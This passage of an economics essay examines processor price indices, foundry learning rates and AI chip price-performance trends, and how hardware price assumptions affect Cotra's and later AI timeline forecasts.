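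Both the 2 nm prices and the cost models are outside estimates, but together they suggest that the cost per transistor at the leading edge is unlikely to fall further for now. Companies still move to new nodes because the chips are faster and use less energy, and some buyers, especially in AI, will pay for those improvements.

### The dispute over processor prices

Buyers of a finished processor care about its speed more than its transistor count. Statisticians therefore try to measure how the price changes for a processor of constant quality. Flamm did this with Intel's list prices for desktop processors from 1996 to 2014. He used a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price. Clock speed, the number of cores, on-chip memory and power consumption were among the features, and whatever change in price they could not explain became the index. The official US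 producer price index shows a similar slowdown:

| Period | Flamm's index, change per year | Official index, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 to April 2004 | −49.6% | −47.1% |
| April 2004 to January 2006 | −9.6% | −25.2% |
| January 2006 to January 2009 | −35.4% | −29.0% |
| January 2009 to November 2010 | −13.3% | −10.7% |
| November 2010 to July 2014 | −3.5% | −4.2% |

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2018) uses the same Intel price lists and finds no slowdown. It estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell about 42% a year in 2000–04, 46% in 2004–09 and 42% in 2009–13, and argues that the official index missed most of the later decline.

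Byrne, Oliner and Sichel start from a change in Intel's pricing. In the early 2000s, Intel steeply cut the list prices of processors as they aged, but by about 2011 it usually left them unchanged. If Intel sells a processor for $300 and a year later introduces one that is 50% faster for the same price, the price per unit of speed falls by a third. But an index that follows each model over time shows no change if the old model's list price stays at $300. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel suspected that large customers got growing discounts on older models, or that few people still bought them. They therefore used only prices from each model's first four quarters, and they measured quality solely by speed on standard benchmark programs.

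Flamm objects that adjusting for speed alone can distort the price index, because other features, such as on-chip memory, also affect what a processor costs to make. In a simulated market where the true fall in price was $10, a regression on speed alone estimated it at $75. Sawyer and So, in a 2017 study that Flamm cites, reproduced the rapid decline after 2009 using early prices and benchmark scores, but the decline became much smaller when they added other features. Early prices also miss the period when processors tend to sell in their largest numbers, which comes after the first four quarters.

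Flamm looked for hidden discounts by comparing list prices with online retail prices for 163 models from 2000 to 2010, and found that their relationship did not change after 2006. But the data end just as Intel's list prices were becoming rigid, so they provide little evidence about the years in which the two estimates differ most.

Prices probably fell faster after 2010 than the 3.5% a year shown by Flamm's index. The regression behind the index gives each processor architecture (the basic design shared by a family of models) its own price level. When a new architecture offers more speed for the same money, the improvement can be counted in that separate price level, leaving the index almost unchanged.

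Benchmark scores are a simpler check. Flamm found that the speed of Intel's desktop processors rose about 60% a year in the late 1990s, 33% in the early 2000s, and only 17–25% from 2005 to 2016. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 because the chips ran too hot. If the price of a typical processor stayed constant, the 2005–2016 gains would have cut the price per unit of speed by about 15–20% a year. That decline is between the two estimates and clearly slower than before. A hedonic index can fall faster if buyers pay a large premium for the fastest models.

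None of these figures measures production cost. After 2010, Intel set out to raise its profit margins while its main rival, AMD, was weak. Weaker competition may therefore explain some of the slowdown in price declines.

### The learning that remains

Even when density hardly rises, a manufacturer can process wafers more cheaply and improve yields. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improve through deliberate engineering work and not simply because a plant makes more chips. Cumulative production is therefore partly a stand-in for engineering effort. Companies lose part of the gain when they move a process to another plant, because some of what the engineers learned applies only to the original plant.

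Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated learning at foundries from 17,089 survey responses by chip designers between 2004 and 2019. The designers reported what they paid for wafers, how many they bought and in which country the foundry was. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for companies without their own plants, and the analysis leaves out memory. Like Irwin and Klenow in their study of DRAM, Goldberg and colleagues inferred marginal costs from prices and market shares. Their estimate depends heavily on whose output counts as experience:

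| What counts as a foundry's experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its own output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

A technology here is a combination of wafer size and the width of the circuit's lines. In the broadest version, which Goldberg and colleagues prefer, a foundry learns about 14% as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own. If the rest of the world has made a million wafers, a newcomer starts with as much experience as if it had made 140,000 itself. It then has to make another 140,000 to double that experience and cut its cost by 22%.

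The evidence for these spillovers is that countries that adopted a technology late, such as China at 90 nm, charged less from the start than Taiwan and Japan had. Learning from abroad would explain the lower prices, but so might subsidies for early production, which Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out. They also had to treat each country as a single foundry. Some of the effect they measure may come from better equipment from shared suppliers, which is closer to outside progress than to learning by doing.

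Low early prices can also hide some of the learning. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that wafers from Taiwan would typically have cost 9% more if its foundries had not cut prices to gain experience sooner.

A learning rate of 22% per doubling doesn't guarantee a steady fall in cost. If a foundry makes the same number of wafers every year and learns only from its own output, its cumulative output takes one year to double after the first year, then two years, then four. New nodes used to restart this process with denser chips. Foundry wafer prices were already falling more slowly before 28 nm. An index by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017), which Flamm reproduces, shows the price of a wafer of constant quality falling 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010.

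Better yield can still make very large chips much cheaper. By the textbook yield formula, a process with 0.1 defects per square centimetre already produces working 1 cm² chips 91% of the time, so halving the defects cuts their cost by only about 5%. For an 8 cm² chip, the same improvement raises the yield from 51% to 69% and cuts the cost by 27%. Eliminating the remaining defects would then add only 44% more working chips, roughly the gain from one year of progress when density doubled every two years.

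## AI processors: price-performance and its use in AI forecasts

An AI processor, such as Nvidia's H100, is a logic chip built to do the many multiplications that AI models need. Buyers can compare these chips by price-performance, the peak computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Price-performance can improve even if transistors don't get cheaper, as long as designers get more calculations out of each one.

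### Performance per dollar since 2023

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, combined sales and price estimates for 24 AI chips. Average performance per dollar spent rose about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and the price of a given amount of performance falls by a third each year. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300, took over sales.

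For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, so chips with a larger share of spending count more. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 but accounted for less than 3% of spending. The GB300 accounted for more than half of spending and gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and the average for all chips was also about 2.3 times the H100's.

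The series therefore mostly reflects how quickly buyers moved to newer chips. The H100's performance per dollar improved only 25% in three years, and Epoch AI gives most other chips a single price throughout. The average rose about 2.5-fold, roughly the difference between the H100 and the GB300, so these three years cover little more than one change of generation. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so its performance per dollar is 37 times as high. Over nine years, that is also an improvement of about 49% a year.

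Performance here means the peak speed on the chip's specification sheet multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes at that speed. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second gets the same score for both. Without this adjustment, the chip would look twice as good if its maker quoted the 8-bit speed.

Real speed also depends on memory, software and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, and the gap between the two figures means that peak speed understates recent progress for this kind of work.

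Epoch AI also uses different kinds of prices for different companies. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, it uses what customers pay, which includes the chip designer's margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. If 60% of Nvidia's price were margin, valuing the GB300 at cost would raise its score from 2.3 to 5.8, about level with the TPU v6e. The large gap between the two chips' scores is therefore weak evidence that Google's is cheaper to make.

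Epoch AI ends the series in 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. The memory shortage may well have slowed the gains in 2026.

### More calculations from each transistor

The investment company ARK Invest (2022) collected specifications and estimated prices for five generations of Nvidia chips. Its figures for the first and last show where the gains came from:

| | K80 (2014) | H100 (2022) | Change |
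|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 14.2 billion | 80 billion | 5.6-fold |
| Estimated price | $5,000 | $19,500 | 3.9-fold |
| Peak operations per second | 8.7 trillion (32-bit) | 2,000 trillion (8-bit) | 230-fold |
| The same, multiplied by bits | 278 trillion | 16,000 trillion | 57-fold |

On these figures, the price per transistor fell by 31% in eight years, or less than 5% a year. The price per bit-operation fell by 93%, because each transistor delivered about ten times as many bit-operations. Price-performance can therefore improve rapidly even if the cost per transistor stalls, as one side claims in the dispute over 28 nm.

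Specialised circuits contributed greatly to improvements in price-performance. Nvidia introduced tensor cores, which only multiply matrices (grids of numbers), in the V100 of 2018. The V100 had 37% more transistors than the P100, but its peak speed for 16-bit numbers was 6.7 times as high. At ARK Invest's estimated prices, the price per unit of peak speed fell by 83% in two years. Designers can still refine tensor cores, but they cannot repeat the gain from introducing them.

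Lower precision also contributed, because chips process shorter numbers faster and researchers learned to train neural networks partly with shorter numbers without losing accuracy. The move from 32 to 8 bits accounts for a factor of four in the 230-fold increase. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year leaves this out, so it understates the gain for buyers who can use shorter numbers. But this source of progress is limited, since the length of a number can be halved only three more times, from 8 bits to 1.

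Packaging places memory beside the processor and can join several chips into one module. The H100 gets data from its memory about six times as fast as the K80, and its links to other chips are 28 times as fast. Faster memory and links let a chip spend more of its time calculating, though they don't raise its peak speed.

### An experience curve for AI compute

Epoch AI does not fit an experience curve, but its table contains enough to make a rough one. Multiplying each chip's performance per dollar by spending gives the compute sold each quarter, counted in bit-operations per second. It rose about 40-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. If cumulative compute grew as fast as quarterly sales, then

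experience exponent = −log 2.5 ÷ log 40 ≈ −0.25

learning rate = 1 − 2^−0.25 ≈ 16%

Epoch AI's fitted trend of 49% a year gives 19% instead.

The estimated learning rate depends on how much compute the industry had sold before 2023. If it had sold none, cumulative compute grew about 165-fold over the period and the learning rate is 12%. If it had already sold ten times the first quarter's amount, cumulative compute grew only 16-fold and the learning rate is 21%. A change in margins would also make the learning rate for costs differ from the rate for prices. If the average margin had widened from 60% to 70%, a learning rate of 16% for prices would mean about 20% for costs.

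All these figures are far below the 44% that Lafond and colleagues found for transistors. With compute growing 40-fold in less than three years, their exponent of −0.849 implies price falls of about 68% a year, twice the actual 33%. AI chips may have a lower learning rate, but they also share much of their experience with other chips. Foundries use the same processes for phone and computer processors, so AI chips started with a large stock of experience, which has grown much more slowly than AI sales. The two exponents are also based on different units, transistors in one case and calculations in the other.

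The timing suggests that release dates affected price-performance more than volume did, at least in the short run. The amount of compute sold grew 7.6-fold in the 15 months to mid-2024, when price-performance barely moved. Over the next 18 months, when price-performance improved fastest, the amount sold grew more slowly, by a factor of 5.3.

Even so, the boom is a useful test because sales growth changed so sharply. In an earlier study of 470 graphics processors (GPUs, which include Nvidia's AI chips) released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, a gain of 33% a year. For the models researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, a gain of 40% a year. Spending on AI chips then grew 16-fold in under three years, but the annual gain rose only to 49%. The comparison is loose, because the older study counted every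 model equally and measured 32-bit speed, but the result still fits a time trend much better than an experience curve as steep as the one for transistors.

A better test of the experience curve against the time trend may come soon. According to Epoch AI's chip page, compute sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than in 2023. If cumulative compute comes to grow at the same rate, learning rates of 16–19% imply that price-performance will improve 26–31% a year, while the time trend implies 49%.

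### ARK Invest's forecast

ARK Invest applied Wright's law to AI chips in 2022 and found a learning rate of 37.5%. It measured the cost of training performance equal to one K80's, including power and cooling over three years. It forecast that this cost would fall from $59 in 2022 to 5 cents in 2030, or about 59% a year. At that pace, performance per dollar would have risen about 11-fold over the period covered by Epoch AI's series, instead of 2.5-fold.

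ARK Invest's forecast requires cumulative compute to grow about 3.7-fold a year, and sales kept pace, with the compute sold each quarter growing at an annual rate of 3.8-fold. But the forecast's learning rate was probably too high, partly because it relied on the newly announced H100. In ARK Invest's figures, the cost per unit fell 38% a year from the K80 to the A100 of 2020, and then 90% in the two years to the H100. ARK Invest also estimated the H100's price at $19,500, whereas Epoch AI uses $30,000 for 2023. The forecast looks much too optimistic so far, but Epoch AI's data can't show exactly by how much, because ARK Invest measured training speed and included running costs.

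### Hardware prices in Cotra's forecast

In an influential 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer would be able to afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute this would take using "biological anchors", such as the computation in a human brain or in all of evolution. Cotra then combined trends in spending on the largest training run, the price of compute, and improvements in algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given result. The median date was 2050.

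According to Epoch AI's summary of Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years from 2025 and level off after falling by a factor of a million, which would take about 50 years. This halving time lies between the one to two years typical before the mid-2000s and the three to four years of 2008–2018. Cotra expected specialised chips and new technologies such as optical computing to help somewhat, but considered the hardware forecast unreliable, especially after 2040. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that a halving time of 2.5 years is too optimistic over 50 years.

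A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, were more pessimistic than Cotra. In a 2022 tournament, they predicted the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calculated that their median answers for 2024 and 2050 implied that the price would halve every 4.1 years. Part of the difference arises because the superforecasters predicted retail prices, whereas Cotra also allowed for bulk discounts and for efficiency gains specific to machine learning.

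Over ten years, a doubling time of 1.7 years makes price-performance 59 times as high, 2.5 years makes it 16 times as high, and 4.1 years only about 5 times. The effect on a forecast date is much smaller, because hardware is just one of the three trends. Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, summarises Cotra's assumptions as spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each doubling about every 2.5 years, until spending growth drops to 3% a year. The table shows how long a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would take under different assumptions:

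| Assumption | While spending doubles every 2.5 years | Once spending grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years | 9.6 years | 12.9 years |
| Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | 11.1 years | 15.8 years |
| Price-performance doubles every 4.1 years | 12.7 years | 19.3 years |
| As in the second row, but algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 5.6 years | 6.6 years |

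The choice between 1.7 and 4.1 years changes the date by about three years while spending is still growing fast, and by more than six years after that. Faster algorithmic progress matters more than either.

Spending also explains most of the disagreement with the superforecasters. When Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending on the biggest training run to double only every 8.4 years. They had not endorsed the rest of Cotra's model, so 2090 is not their own forecast.

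### Did the result rest on Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford even an extremely wasteful way of training AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) replies that the continuation of Moore's law is only one of several background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date.

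The table above suggests that nostalgebraist's criticism is stronger for forecasts about distant dates. Once spending can no longer grow much faster than the economy, nearly all growth in effective compute has to come from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Hardware prices matter less for forecasts about the next few years.

Astral Codex Ten found that Cotra's assumptions about hardware prices and spending were fairly close. The main error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said that this part of the model received the least attention. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

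These figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Crox's updated model predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually all cognitive work) around 2030, more than ten years earlier than Davidson's did. The change comes partly from faster growth in effective compute and partly from Crox's much lower estimate of the compute that full automation would require, and neither depends much on the price of hardware.

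### Would slower spending slow hardware progress?

Cotra's price assumption is a time trend with a ceiling. Davidson instead ties hardware progress to research, using a model in which each doubling of cumulative research spending produces a fixed number of doublings in price-performance:

doublings produced = growth of price-performance ÷ growth of cumulative research spending

For GPUs from 2006 to 2022, this ratio is 28% ÷ 5.4%, or about 5.2. It amounts to an experience curve with cumulative research spending in place of cumulative chip production, and it has the same weakness as the curve for milk. Expressed as a learning rate, 5.2 doublings of price-performance per doubling of research would be 97%. The rate is this extreme because cumulative research takes about 13 years to double.

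Davidson guesses that annual research spending could grow about 17% a year once governments and companies recognise the economic value of advanced AI. Price-performance would then double about every nine months, but only after a long delay, because growth in cumulative spending takes years to catch up. If annual spending had been growing 5% a year and switched to 17%, cumulative spending would be growing about 8% a year after five years and 12% after ten. In the model, research also becomes less productive as chips approach physical limits. The model leaves out the possibility that strong demand will raise chip prices, so its results are closer to costs than to what buyers will pay.

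The same reasoning implies that hardware progress would slow if spending on AI chips levelled off, since chipmakers would have less revenue to put into research. An experience curve also implies a slowdown. If the compute sold each quarter stayed at its late-2025 level, then at a learning rate of 16%, price-performance would improve by 19% in the first year, 11% in the second and less than 8% in the third.

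Davidson's historical figures give this some support. Price-performance grew by 0.61 log points a year from 1970 to 2008 but 0.23 from 2008 to 2018, while growth in cumulative research spending slowed from 8.5% to 5.4%. If research had stayed as productive, the slower growth in spending would have reduced the gain to about 0.38. That accounts for roughly three-fifths of the slowdown, and the rest would be due to less productive research or other causes.

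The main reply is that price-performance has improved steadily for decades, and forecasters could extend the trend without knowing how much the industry spent. The earlier Epoch AI study cites an estimate that the price-performance of computer processors has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, through several complete changes of technology. But production and research also grew through most of that period, and Sahal's identity implies that a steady trend would then appear whether or not they caused the progress. The long record is a good reason to extend the trend while spending keeps growing, but a much weaker reason to expect the trend to continue through a long halt in that growth.

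Prices could even fall faster at first if spending slowed, because chip designers would have to compete harder for orders. If a designer's margin shrank from 70% to 30% while its costs stayed the same, its prices would fall by 57%. Buyers would gain as much as from two years of progress at 49% a year, even if the chips did not improve.
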